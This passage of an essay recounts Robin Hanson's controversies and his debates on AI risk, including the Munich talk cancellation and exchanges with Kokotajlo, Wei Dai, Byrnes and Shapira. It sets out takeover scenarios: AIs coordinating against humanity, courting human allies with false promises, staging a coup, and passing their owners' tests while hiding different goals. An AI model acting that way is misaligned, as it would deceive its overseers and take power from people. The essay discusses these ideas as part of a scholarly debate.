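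Gelman's objection would also apply to a good deal of writing about advanced AI, including some of Hanson's, but he didn't apply it to AI. One of Gelman's commenters said they had stopped reading Hanson years earlier because of his posts about uploading minds to computers and about why we see no aliens.

### "Two Types of Envy"

On April 23, 2018, a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto and killed ten people. He had identified himself online with "incels", or involuntary celibates, an internet subculture of men who resent women for not sleeping with them. Hanson published *Two Types of Envy* three days later. He began by saying he had long been puzzled that most of the concern he heard about inequality focused on income differences between families in the same country at the same time, which he considered the smallest of at least seven kinds. The podcast Economics Detective (2018) traced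 the theme through his earlier posts, starting with one from October 2009 on why nobody talks about unequal beauty.

Hanson took incels as a new example. In a sentence that Econlib (2018) reprinted, he wrote that people with much less access to sex might plausibly "suffer to a similar degree as those with low income", and might also hope to gain by organizing, lobbying for redistribution and at least implicitly threatening violence. He was mainly criticizing people who worry about unequal incomes. He thought that if they cared about inequality as such, they should have some sympathy for this complaint too, but he saw mostly contempt. He suspected that much talk about inequality was meant to induce envy and so build support for taking from the rich. He was again applying his theory of hidden motives, this time to a subject on which many of his readers had strong feelings.

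In *Own Troll* (2018), the philosopher John Holbo treated the post as a provocation that had backfired. He wrote that Hanson had meant to embarrass people who favor redistributing goods, but that forcibly redistributing sex sounds a lot like rape, and it is easy to explain why someone might favor redistributing goods but not sex.

The press mostly read it the same way. In June, Hanson's *Responses to Sex Inequality Critics* answered nine articles from the eight outlets with the most web traffic among those that had mentioned him. Writers in the Los Angeles Times and Cosmopolitan took him to mean that men have a right to sex. Motherboard, a technology site, summarized his post as a crude demand on women, which it put in quotation marks. Hanson replied that he had neither said nor believed this. He wrote that he had proposed no right for anyone and had been talking about both sexes. He argued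 that a policy could let either person refuse any sex act, much as income redistribution leaves employers and workers free to refuse each other. He also said several times that he had little interest in incels and was asking about sexual inequality in general.

Alexandra Scaggs objected on more economic grounds in the Financial Times, arguing that people can transfer income, which is a flow of wealth, but not sex, which is an agreement between two people. Hanson replied that most income comes from jobs, which are also agreements between two people that neither can transfer, and that governments redistribute income anyway. The reply is clever but incomplete, because governments redistribute income by taxing money and paying it out, and sex has no equivalent of money. Hanson's post had mentioned cash as compensation, and he had also suggested legal prostitution, training, and the promotion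 of monogamy. None of these policies takes sex from those who have a lot and gives it to those who have little. But Hanson had also written in the post that sex could be "directly redistributed", and it is understandable that readers found that alarming.

Some critics said that extreme poverty kills people while celibacy only makes them unhappy. Hanson answered that in rich countries, keeping people alive accounts for only a tiny fraction of redistribution, and the friend who defended him on Econlib agreed. Weissmann pressed him on this in a Slate interview, part of which Econlib (2018) reprinted in a separate post. Hanson said that almost everyone in a rich society is rich compared with the median person in history. When Weissmann asked whether not dying was really the standard they wanted to use, Hanson pointed out that Weissmann had brought it up, and Weissmann moved on.

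In his earlier article, Weissmann had attacked Hanson's judgment as well as the post. He thought Hanson liked to raise questions about volatile subjects without taking a clear position, which he called a cheap provocateur's trick. He wrote that if Hanson was really baffled that people worry more about money than about whether a few internet users can find partners, that showed "a basic lack of human understanding as well as intellectual laziness". Hanson replied that academics are often expected to study policies without endorsing them, and that saying other acts may be as harmful as rape does not minimize rape.

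In The New Yorker, Jia Tolentino called the post a "flippantly dehumanizing thought experiment" and contrasted it with a "rigorous essay" by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. A second article in Slate drew the same contrast. So a writer in 2018 could discuss who gets sex and who doesn't and keep the critics' respect. This is only weak evidence that Hanson's name was the problem, because Srinivasan also made a different argument, from the left, and made it more carefully.

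Weissmann's criticism would be the easiest of these to extend to AI, because someone who lacks a basic understanding of people might well misjudge how owners, generals and customers will behave around powerful machines. None of the nine passages Hanson quoted makes that connection. The only machines in them are sex robots, which two of the writers mention.

### The cancelled talk

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community and supports much of the work on AI risk. Hanson was in good standing with effective altruists when he wrote the 2018 post. A month earlier, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in the movement, had published *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with him about hidden motives.

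In mid-July 2020 the movement's local group in Munich invited Hanson to speak at its August meetup, an online event for which it expected 25 to 30 people. He agreed to talk about reforming tort law, the law under which people sue for harm done to them. According to the group's public statement (EA Munich, 2020), its eight volunteer organizers were advertising the event to other institutions on August 4 when they learned of some of his writing on rape and sex and the criticism of it. They asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups, for advice, then voted six to one, with one neutral, to cancel.

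The organizers mainly worried that people would connect Hanson's controversial statements with effective altruism, which would hurt a group that regularly introduces newcomers to the movement. They also doubted that they could moderate the discussion well. Finally, they wrote that even if Hanson dealt only in hypotheticals, people often take these as recommendations, or use his standing to lend them credibility, and this "might rekindle misogynistic sentiments" whatever he intended. In raising this concern, they also mentioned a tweet he wrote about Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States. The organizers disagreed among themselves about how strong these reasons were.

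The statement does not mention AI or criticize what Hanson planned to say about tort law. The group wrote that he had raised "interesting and valuable ideas" and linked to a recording of a 2019 talk on the same subject. The organizers' willingness to share his argument suggests that they refused to host him almost entirely because of the harm they expected from being associated with him.

One of the organizers later said that a potential partner organization had found the bad press about Hanson and told the group it could not work with them if they hosted him. The organizer was also thinking of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose views on disability have brought protesters to his talks in Germany, and was aware that only one of the group's last fifteen speakers had been a woman. At the time, cancelling had seemed less risky than managing the event. The organizer came to think it had been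 a mistake not to consider how the cancellation itself would look.

Julia Wise, the group's main adviser at CEA, had told them that either decision could be reasonable. She had looked at what she thought was the same talk and warned them that Hanson suggests torture as a possible punishment without, as far as she could see, answering the obvious objections. Another critic thought "tort law reform" was far too mild a name for a libertarian plan to replace all criminal law with a private system. The topic might have caused trouble anyway, but the organizers did not give it as a reason for cancelling.

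### The dispute over the decision

In *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes*, an October 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks argued that the decision betrayed the movement's principles. Effective altruists say they want to discover important moral problems that others have missed, and people who look for such problems will often sound strange or offensive. Larks counted Hanson's posts on sexual inequality as research of this kind. Larks also argued that the complaints about the posts had no bearing on tort law. Organizers have a reason not to invite a sleep scientist to lecture on sleep when critics show that his book is full of errors, but the Slate article had barely tried to show that Hanson was wrong about anything.

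Larks also accused the group of inconsistency because it had hosted a talk on psychedelic drugs the month before. He thought it absurd to fear that a video call on tort law with about thirty people could set back feminism. A defender of the group answered that it worried about Hanson's ideas becoming more popular over time and did not want to contribute to this.

Larks thought that not inviting Hanson in the first place would have been no better if done for the same reasons. He compared this to American employment law, which lets a firm dismiss a worker for almost any reason except a few forbidden ones, such as race. In his view, a local group may decline to invite someone because the schedule is full or the topic doesn't fit, but should not do so to appease people who are attacking that person.

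One commenter replied that a local group's meetings exist mainly to attract people to effective altruism, and that it makes no sense to choose a speaker who will repel them. Wise reported that another group had hosted Singer and was known for the next two years as "the group that invited Peter Singer".

Others argued about whether giving in to pressure is ever right. One told Larks that everyone would cancel a speaker if someone credibly threatened to set off bombs over the appearance, so other people's reactions can sometimes be a good enough reason. Another commenter distinguished threats from warnings. A policy of never yielding can deter people who threaten to hurt you only to change your decision, because they gain nothing by making the threat. But it won't deter someone who would break with you anyway because she finds the speaker abhorrent. She is warning you of the consequences of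 your choice. This commenter thought that much of the pressure on the Munich group, including the partner's refusal to work with them, was probably a warning in this sense. He pointed out that rationalists had used similar pressure that summer, when they cancelled subscriptions and organized petitions to stop the New York Times from printing Scott Alexander's legal name.

One commenter denied that Hanson was an ally of the movement, since he had claimed that altruism is signaling with selfish motives and had told people to save their money and give it away later. The commenter wrote that Hanson deserved the respect due to any decent academic, but no special loyalty. The commenter did hold Hanson's cynicism against him, but as a reason not to defend him, and did not complain about his views on AI.

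People in the thread who mentioned his work on AI counted it in his favor. Larks listed the foom debate and the writing on brain emulations among the reasons to be grateful to Hanson, and said he had written extensively about AI before it was a major concern of the movement. Another supporter named the speed of AI takeoff as one of the central debates he had contributed to. Both were defending him, so they had reason to bring up his achievements. But his critics had as much reason to bring up anything that made him look unreliable, and they did not cite his views on AI against him, though many of them presumably thought he was wrong.

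Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then studying how advanced AI might arrive, came closest to judging Hanson's ideas separately from Hanson himself. He thought the group had given in to political bullying. He also wrote that he was "not a huge fan" of Hanson and would probably say no if a friend wanted to bring him to a birthday party, but that he respected him "quite a lot as an intellectual".

A CEA employee expressed a related regret in *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*. The employee considered the Slate article uncharitable but thought that some of Hanson's writing had probably reduced his influence. If Hanson had left it unpublished or edited it more carefully, the employee argued, "his best and most important ideas" would have had a better chance of improving the world. The employee didn't say which ideas had suffered, and admitted that the controversies might also have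 led people to the good ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Larks quoted, doubted that Hanson could have had the ideas without also causing offense, because he thought both came from Hanson's disregard for what people would say about him.

Hanson gave his view to a LessWrong member, who published part of their correspondence with his permission. The member had argued that it is reasonable to infer a person's morals and politics from the factual claims he chooses to make, even if he disowns the inference, because the two often go together. Hanson granted that people may suspect each other of many things on weak clues, but he thought they should have much better evidence before making public accusations and asking organizations to fire people or cancel their speeches. The same distinction applies to discounting his views on AI. A reader who privately trusts Hanson less because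 of the 2010 post needs only a weak correlation between bad judgment about rape and bad judgment about AI, but nobody in these disputes offered evidence for even a weak one.

### Invitations after the scandals

Most people who wrote about the Munich decision on the forum disapproved of it. One participant thought the group had made the wrong choice but was entitled to make it. He could think of nobody, except perhaps Singer, who was both as controversial as Hanson and as closely connected to effective altruism. Even so, he would have been surprised if most other groups had withdrawn the invitation.

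Organizations concerned with AI risk continued to invite Hanson to discuss it. The AI Impacts interview came the year after the Toronto post, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* places the Future of Life Institute podcast 27 months after the Munich group cancelled his talk. The Future of Humanity Institute also kept him as a research associate. He therefore remained acceptable to some of the field's main institutions, whether or not they agreed with his arguments.

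But a decision not to invite someone, unlike a withdrawn invitation, leaves no public record. Wei Dai had worried in 2012 that LessWrong was losing its good contrarians. After the Munich talk was cancelled, he reported that effective altruists were writing privately to say they feared a culture of cancellation but could not say so in public. The CEA employee had received similar messages from people on both sides. People this careful about what they say might also hesitate to cite Hanson.

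AI researchers also worry about whom they are associated with. A LessWrong commenter explained that the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on making AI safe, has a separate web address partly for people who would not want to post on LessWrong. The commenter also warned that the safer a site becomes politically, the less people like Hanson will want to be there, because it is easier to have ideas like his without having to think about what is safe to say. The researchers in this example were protecting themselves from LessWrong's reputation, not specifically from Hanson's.

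## The 2022 complaint that nobody engaged him any more

The Munich organizers told Hanson publicly why they did not want him, but on AI risk he complained that people did not engage with him at all. He opened *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on Overcoming Bias on June 23, 2022, by recalling that in the early years he had been a skeptic but "part of the conversation". He wrote that the conversation had since grown much larger, and that it seemed years since anyone in it had engaged him on the subject.

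Hanson accepted that most people who write about AI risk disagree with him and that he might be missing something they all understand. He asked readers to help him find it and did not accuse anyone of prejudice. But he also gave a reason not to put too much weight on their agreement. Advocates can get far more resources than skeptics can, and people who look into AI risk and find it unconvincing usually go and work on something else, so the ones who stay and write are a biased sample. This is a fair warning against judging the question by how many writers are on each side, but it applies to almost any specialized field, including the study of prediction markets, and it doesn't show who is right.

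### The question for people who reject foom

Hanson aimed the post mainly at people who find Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden AI takeover far-fetched but still want work on controlling AI to start now. He wrote that he was "honestly puzzled" by them.

Protections such as competition and liability insurance usually let people fix problems as they appear. Foom would remove those protections, because the first serious failure would hit everybody and leave no chance to try again. Anyone who expects foom should therefore start work on AI risk early, but people who don't expect it need another reason to think that waiting is dangerous.

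Hanson had put numbers on part of this in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might arrive. He supposed that human-level AI was about two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in a single jump that could come at any time, the chance of it coming next year is about 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing. If it will arrive through a great many small steps, the steps average out and the total might vary by only 10 percent either way, to between 180 and 220 years, with almost no chance of it coming next year.

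The example shows why Hanson cares so much about lumpiness, but it depends heavily on the average wait being two centuries. If the average were ten years, gradual progress would put the arrival nine to eleven years away, and someone could think that was too little time without believing in foom.

In the post, Hanson also answered two worries that do not involve AI taking control. The first was about jobs. He had studied American data that rate about 800 kinds of job on a five-point scale of automation, and he reported that over two decades workers in more automated occupations had seen no average change in their wages or numbers. The second was that society depends on a fragile mix of habits and institutions that AI could upset. He answered that people have feared the same from immigration, genetic engineering and gay marriage, and that anyone who feels this way should try to slow change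 in general. That answer fits badly with his own forecast, because if AI is the most likely cause of an economy that doubles every few months, people who want to slow change have good reason to begin with AI.

The step about insurance is the weakest. Insurers cover isolated failures, such as car crashes, with money from the many customers who have no accident, so they cannot cover a failure that strikes every customer at once. Armies likewise restrain one another only if they don't all slip out of control together. Hanson gave this possibility a single sentence in the Overcoming Bias post, and the most detailed reply he received was about that sentence. He wrote that Yudkowsky alternatively expects all advanced AIs to merge into one system and so defeat the checks that competition provides, which he called quite implausible.

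### Kokotajlo's reply

A LessWrong member shared the post there within three days in *Linkpost* (2022). The member called it an interesting critique but thought Hanson was wrong, and wanted to see how others would respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given his mixed opinion of Hanson in the Munich dispute, wrote the longest response.

Kokotajlo began by explaining that he did not feel like replying because Hanson "isn't engaging with the arguments for risk" and was offering his own argument for safety instead. He noted that plenty of people who expect gradual progress still worry that AI systems will seize power. One he named was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Kokotajlo wrote that Hanson should read what such people had written and say which premise he rejected.

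Or Hanson could take *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo published in 2021, and mark whatever seemed implausible. They could revise the story and continue it until the machines attempted a coup, which Kokotajlo expected in 2027 or 2028. Hanson would then have to explain why nobody should take the possibility seriously. If he still thought it unlikely, Kokotajlo would challenge him to write an equally detailed story that he found more plausible.

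Hanson starts from how technologies have usually behaved and wants a reason to expect an exception, while Kokotajlo wants to know where a particular story goes wrong. Hanson had some reason to be wary of Kokotajlo's approach, because a story can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, it has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. But Kokotajlo didn't need this exact story to come true, only some story that ended the same way, and Hanson can't tell from his general argument how many such stories there are.

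Kokotajlo said he was not motivated to engage, but he skimmed the post, picked one point to dispute "because I'm lazy", and argued it over several long comments. He quoted from a list of dangers that Yudkowsky had published that month. Yudkowsky had written that in a world with twenty superintelligences that want different things, the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other and not with humanity. The machines don't have to merge for this to happen. They can stay separate, and even remain rivals, as long as they reach a bargain that leaves people out. The claim Hanson had called implausible was therefore stronger than the one he needed to refute.

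Kokotajlo supported the weaker claim with history. He suggested that a tiger must be bewildered by the way human hunters come to each other's aid, and that hunter-gatherers who raided one farming village must have been just as surprised when its neighbors sent a professional army after them. European powers fought each other constantly but still divided much of the world among themselves. He imagined a "Hansonian prophet" who assured a Native American tribe that the laws and alliances Europeans used to keep the peace would protect the tribe too.

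He also gave a reason that does not depend on any parallel. If several factions of AIs compete for power and people join most of them to defeat one, the winners must then decide whom to turn on next. AI systems would keep gaining power relative to people, so people would have less and less to offer an ally, and eventually every faction would do better without them. Kokotajlo expected factions to court human support early on with false promises. He added that there might never be rival factions, because the systems could all be copies of one model or come from similar training.

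### Horses and Atlantis

Hanson replied to Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast that he saw nothing in it that people should prepare for. Kokotajlo conceded that the catastrophe came in a later part he had never written, and he sketched it in a paragraph. By around 2027, the chatbots in his story would be capable planners, better than any human at persuasion and programming. They would gain influence slowly and then quickly, and well before 2030 or so some coalition of AIs would firmly control the world's future.

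Hanson wrote that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but doubted "that they naturally form a coalition of them against us". Kokotajlo had compared people to horses, which humans ganged up on. Hanson answered that horses are terrible at coordination compared with humans. Horses also did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse, whereas people will build AI systems and put them to work inside human institutions for many different owners.

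Kokotajlo accepted the first difference but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that horses could have gone on strike even in the twentieth century if they had been clever enough to organize, and he thought people would be as far behind AIs in this respect as horses are behind people. He agreed that building the AIs is a huge advantage, but only if people use it to solve alignment or to limit what the machines can do. He did not think it mattered much that the AIs would start out as servants, and he used an imaginary country to explain why.

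Kokotajlo's Atlantis is an island in the middle of the ocean with the technology of ancient Greece and large deposits of oil, coal and gold. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can invade. Europeans reach it in 1500 and may land only with the natives' permission. Atlanteans may use European guns and machines, but their religion forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. He included this rule because he expects people to use what AIs invent without being able to keep up with the research. Trade flourishes, and Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy, including its research.

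Kokotajlo wrote that, by Hanson's reasoning, the Atlanteans should still be safely in charge in 1800, because the change was gradual and the Europeans came as servants on Atlantean terms. He found this very hard to believe given how such encounters have gone, and thought the Atlanteans should have been afraid in 1500.

The story weakens Hanson's case by showing that gradual change and a humble start are not enough to keep the original owners in control. But it also assumes much of what Hanson had questioned. Real colonists shared homelands, religions and governments, which gave them reasons to side with each other against the people they worked among. Hanson doubted that machines with rival owners would share anything comparable. Kokotajlo's better answer to that doubt was the argument about shifting alliances, which depends only on people growing weaker and not on the machines being loyal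 to each other. Hanson did not reply to either the story or this argument, and their exchange ended with the Atlantis story.

Another reader then asked for key readings on how AIs might coordinate. Kokotajlo knew of no single text with all the arguments, so he listed the main ones. Humans are probably far from the best possible at cooperating, so machines should eventually surpass them at it, as they should at other things. AIs might have methods that people lack, such as reading each other's source code. Coordination has improved over history and should keep improving. Ordinary humans have organized successful coups, so slightly cleverer conspirators could presumably do the same. He granted that someone might train AIs to be bad at cooperating, or reward them for betraying each other, but he did not expect this to happen by default.

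That last concession brings Kokotajlo's view closer to Hanson's than either acknowledged. Hanson relies on AI systems to keep one another in check, and Kokotajlo thought such checks were possible if somebody designed them. The two could have discussed whether ordinary commercial competition would produce these checks without deliberate design.

The request for readings also exposed a problem with Kokotajlo's opening complaint. He had told Hanson to read the case for risk, but he could not name a full account of the point that turned out to divide them, and his own forecast stopped before the disaster.

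### What other LessWrong readers made of the post

Most of the other comments under the link were short and civil. One reader thought Hanson's argument was "pretty good", citing an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who helped found a large funder of work on AI risk, that there is a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI this century. In that case, people today know very little about what they would be trying to control. The reader still favored working on it now because they expected superintelligence within decades. A reply, probably Hanson's, said that an early date isn't enough, because there also has to be something useful to do now that beats investing the money. A third person answered that a two-in-three chance of a technology that might kill everyone is easily the most important thing going on, and that they would stop caring only if the chance in their lifetime were below 10 percent.

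One commenter did bring up Hanson's other work, saying they were "slightly baffled" that someone who had examined the failings of corporations so lucidly could think that policing a group of AIs with identical goals would be much the same task. Another pointed out that Hanson had called the identical goals implausible. The first commenter replied that the real difficulty was the idea that human agencies such as the FBI could offer stiff competition to one company's AI. The first commenter admired Hanson's cynicism about institutions and expected it to make him more worried about AI, rather than treating it as a reason to discount his views on the subject.

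A second member, who had searched LessWrong for the link and missed the first post, posted it again on June 26. The replies were harsher. One complaint was that Hanson seemed to think AI could go wrong only by ceasing to do what people want, and that the views he attributed to Yudkowsky and the alignment community were "strawmen of the most flagrant variety". The thread ends with the words "This article is trash." The complaint has some basis in the sentence about merging, but it also misdescribes Hanson, who had discussed lost jobs and drifting values and had spent weeks in 2008 establishing what Yudkowsky meant by foom.

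The second member introduced the link by saying that Hanson had been quiet for a while since the foom debate, though he had published posts on AI risk in 2017 and 2019. A LessWrong member interested enough to share his work had apparently missed them, which is good evidence that people were paying less attention to him. No comment in either thread mentions his posts about sex, the Munich talk or his taste for unpopular opinions.

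### The replies of 2019

People had answered Hanson at some length in 2019. In August 2017 he had written that AI risk had become "something of an industry", with more going on than he could follow, and that as far as he could tell foom was still the main reason for society to worry about it now. Wei Dai drafted a reply that month but left it in a folder, and later could not remember why. He posted it as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* in 2019, when another of Hanson's posts reminded him of it.

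Wei Dai gave four reasons for urgency that do not depend on foom. Property rights may not survive when AIs are far more capable than humans. Giving an AI the right values is an extra and probably expensive requirement for its designers, so careful developers may never catch up if careless ones get there first. Control of the economy could pass to AIs at a pace that is slow for them but fast for us. And a superintelligent AI might change what people believe and want, even if their property remained secure.

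Hanson replied in the discussion that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them, not on time, so a society that saves its money can make a great effort once it sees danger. Several readers objected. One doubted that fifty mediocre physicists could have replaced Einstein, or that fifty Einsteins would have invented general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that output in software projects equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a team that grows from 10 people to 1,000 only triples its output, so a late push on that scale would still need a third of the time. Whether Hanson's advice to wait is sound depends a great deal on whether more resources can make up for less time in solving alignment, and nobody in the thread had data on that.

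Hanson also brought his theory of motives into the argument. He said that people in most research areas ask for more funding for their own area, so everyone else needs more than their word. Wei Dai answered that he took no salary for this work, and that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was spending his own money on other people's research. Dai granted that they might be biased in other ways.

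Hanson then asked for the best argument that human-level AI was close enough to justify a lot of effort. Wei Dai said he knew of no really good one, since most people relied on intuition or on surveys of AI researchers. He said his own case did not need one, because alignment might involve philosophical problems that would take a century to solve even if work began at once. Christiano had estimated a 15 percent chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. Wei Dai asked how high the probabilities would have to be before Hanson thought substantial work worthwhile, but Hanson did not answer.

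He also had an exchange that year with Christiano, who had described how AI could go badly without foom. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson read him as worried about the agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone you hire to serve your interests. Hanson told AI Impacts he had objected that nothing in the economic literature suggests this problem gets worse when the person hired is smarter. Christiano replied that he had not been talking about an agency problem. Hanson was "kind of baffled", because he thought that was the whole point. They were trying to answer each other but disagreed about what Christiano was claiming.

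Wei Dai addressed Hanson again in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He argued that if AIs can merge cheaply, it would probably be futile to pursue Hanson's suggestion that people rely on the laws AIs use to keep peace among themselves. Hanson dismissed the merging claim in a parenthesis three years later, although this detailed case for it was already available.

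### The AI Impacts interview

Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts on September 5, 2019. They asked how valuable it was to work on AI risk now, how far off human-level AI was, how many people should be preparing for it, and what evidence would change his mind. Near the end, Bergal asked whom else they should talk to, and Hanson complained that although he had written about AI risk periodically over the years, "I get very little engagement". In his account, Yudkowsky and others debated critics early on, then stopped once they had funding and recognition and could get on with their work. He said that this made some sense, but that his criticisms had been "just sitting and waiting".

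Hanson thought people in the field still answered some critics but chose them by status. When a famous person made a careless remark about AI risk at a conference, he said, people rushed to explain what that person had misunderstood, while the critics who had thought about it longest got much less attention. This would explain his loss of attention without reference to his reputation as a contrarian. If he was right, an obscure but agreeable economist with the same arguments would have received no more attention than he did.

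The complaint was an overstatement, since Hanson had had exchanges with Wei Dai and Christiano only months earlier. He seems to have wanted something more like the 2008 debate, with a committed opponent who stayed for weeks. He suggested that AI Impacts raise money for an event where the two sides could talk.

The interview itself only partly met that standard. Hanson told Bergal and Long that they were relying on him to know the arguments he was supposed to answer, and that he could engage them better if they took a position. Bergal said they had not thought of the interview as a substitute for a conversation. "But it is", Hanson replied. Bergal then summarized what other interviewees believed. Some thought that human-level AI might arrive within about twenty years and look much like existing systems, which would make it useful to study those systems now. Christiano, for example, hoped to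 use a combination of AIs to check the safety of a slightly smarter one, and to repeat the process. Hanson did not object to such work if the date was right, but he thought the date very unlikely.

Bergal (2019) concluded in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that much of Hanson's disagreement about how much attention AI should get came from his long timelines. This account of the dispute fits the explanation of mutual neglect.

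Bergal also described two reasons for silence that have nothing to do with Hanson. When Hanson suggested that people with economic arguments about AI should submit them to economists for criticism, Bergal answered that they were mostly "vaguely in people's heads". Some people in the community also felt that anyone with a concrete model predicting AI very soon should perhaps not publish it. A critic like Hanson could therefore ask for the best case against him and get no answer because nobody had written it down or because its author thought it too dangerous to publish.

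Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, published *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* later that November. He disagreed with almost all of the interview but highly recommended it, and he engaged with it point by point. Hanson had proposed a book about the future in which AI risk would take up one chapter of twenty. Byrnes could not think what the other nineteen would be about, because he expected either that technology would stop advancing or that AI would dominate everything that followed.

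Byrnes had also answered Hanson's 2022 question two and a half years before Hanson asked it. He argued that if it takes N years to build human-level AI and N plus five years to learn how to make it safe, there will be a disaster even if progress is perfectly smooth. He imagined a decade or two of steadily worse accidents. People would propose plenty of fixes for each one, but these would either fail or make the system less useful, and developers would keep trying more powerful designs. He thought early work could also steer research away from dangerous kinds of AI while they were still far from completion, which would be much easier than persuading the whole world not to run a finished program.

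He also made a good objection to Hanson's evidence from citations. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture for about a century when Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. Citations in mathematics follow the same distribution as in other fields, so that distribution evidently allows an occasional sudden advance that outsiders do not expect. Hanson could have replied that one theorem is much narrower than "mental tasks" in general, but he did not join the comments.

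If that was the last substantial reply before June 2022, Hanson had gone two years and seven months without one, so his word "years" was accurate. His puzzlement is harder to defend, because he wrote in 2022 as if people who reject foom had given no reason for starting early. Wei Dai and Byrnes had each given several in 2019, and Hanson had discussed Wei Dai's reasons with him.

### Neglect on other subjects

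Hanson had complained before about how attention was distributed. In *Idea Talkers Clump*, which the blog Book and Sword quoted, he reported meeting people who were angry with him, "indignant even", for writing a book about the wrong scenario. They expected ordinary software to reach human level before anyone emulated a brain. He estimated that ordinary AI already received at least a hundred times as much attention as emulations, and could not see why one more book on the less popular subject should annoy anyone.

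He has since said much the same about cultural drift, his idea that modern societies are changing their values in harmful directions. In the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, he said he had struggled for three years to get people to engage with the subject and was still trying to understand why. A reader of his blog suggested two reasons that don't require any ill will toward Hanson, which are that the idea is abstract and that other causes, such as climate change, already compete to be seen as the main problem of our time.

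Hanson's repeated complaint on unrelated subjects could mean that a bad reputation follows him from one subject to another, or that he expects more replies than most writers get. Almost anyone who had once had Yudkowsky's full attention would have found the years after 2008 disappointing, and people working on AI risk no longer needed to debate Hanson, their first critic, to attract attention.

Hanson had also turned to other topics. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* records eight items between September 17, 2021 and April 5, 2022, all about aliens. Given that, and his admission that he had read little of the recent work, it is not surprising that people who worked on AI full time had stopped thinking of him as someone they needed to answer. Judging by the written record, he lost their attention more through mutual neglect than because of his reputation. When he did speak up in 2022, a researcher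 who had said openly that he was not a fan replied at length within days. Hanson's discussions with Wei Dai in 2019 and Kokotajlo in 2022 both stopped when it was his turn to answer.

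## Restatements from 2023 to 2026 and the answers they drew

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Hanson wrote that the people who discuss AI risk had stopped engaging with him. Many more people were soon arguing about AI risk, and some wanted to hear from a longtime skeptic. The Bankless podcast, which had given Yudkowsky an episode to explain why he expects AI to kill everyone, brought Hanson on to answer him in *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). Hanson also restated his views in writing, twice in the spring of 2023 and again in mid-2026.

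### "AI Risk, Again" and Liron Shapira's reply

Hanson published *AI Risk, Again* on March 3, 2023, when his Twitter feed was full of people calling chatbot makers irresponsible. After setting out his economic forecast, he listed what foom would require. One small venture would have to stumble on an innovation powerful enough for it to surpass the rest of the world combined, and keep competitors from using it in the meantime. The resulting system would have to be an agent with its own plans and coordinate its enormous internal workings very well. It would also have to pass its owners' tests and later turn out to have entirely different goals.

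Hanson granted that all this was logically possible, but he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely. Based on past economic transitions, he expected the next one to take about a decade, leaving plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. In a note added four days later, he wrote that even if text-predicting chatbots reached human performance, they could not try to foom unless they were also highly competent at designing and testing new kinds of AI.

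Liron Shapira, who later started a podcast of debates about AI doom, replied on LessWrong within about a day. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), he expressed "huge respect" for Hanson's rationality and said Hanson's insights constantly amazed him, with "one weird exception", AI risk. He then quoted most of Hanson's post and objected to it piece by piece.

Shapira mainly objected to Hanson's forecasting from past growth. He asked readers to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. He argued that anyone answering would work out the physical effects of the blast instead of consulting the history of economic growth. Only then could they tell whether growth trends were relevant. He concluded that he had no idea when Hanson's method was supposed to apply.

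This is partly fair. Hanson does need to explain why growth trends are the right ones to extend, and another LessWrong reader pointed out that a forecast based on three earlier transitions should have enormous error bars. But people know the physics of bombs, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson made this point in the comments, complaining that Shapira called his estimate arbitrary but offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". The reply was that very capable planning systems are probably simple, so the path to the first one need not be long. That gives a reason to be uncertain about the speed but doesn't provide an estimate.

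Shapira also rejected the comparison with large organizations, which Hanson regards as superintelligences that people already control. Shapira expected AIs to be much cleverer than any organization, so he thought we could learn very little about controlling them from managing companies. Hanson replied, more convincingly, that one AI becomes vastly cleverer than all the others only after it has foomed, so its cleverness can't explain why its owners failed to notice and stop its early growth.

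Another commenter offered an explanation that didn't assume superintelligence. The commenter said that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt training when a model acquired them, and that managers might decide to carry on anyway. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter replied that commercial software is still full of bugs, and that a hostile AI was unlikely to drive customers away before it was ready to act.

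Hanson had written that people who worry about AI often rely on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an immense loss justifies a large sacrifice. Shapira rightly answered that most of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more, and that anyone who believes this needs no special argument to be alarmed.

Some of his other rebuttals are only assertions. He replied to the point about internal coordination by saying that a superintelligent AI's powers would dwarf the difficulty. A reader in a separate LessWrong discussion of Hanson's post gave a reason: training adjusts every part of a neural network toward one objective, which no chief executive can do to employees' brains.

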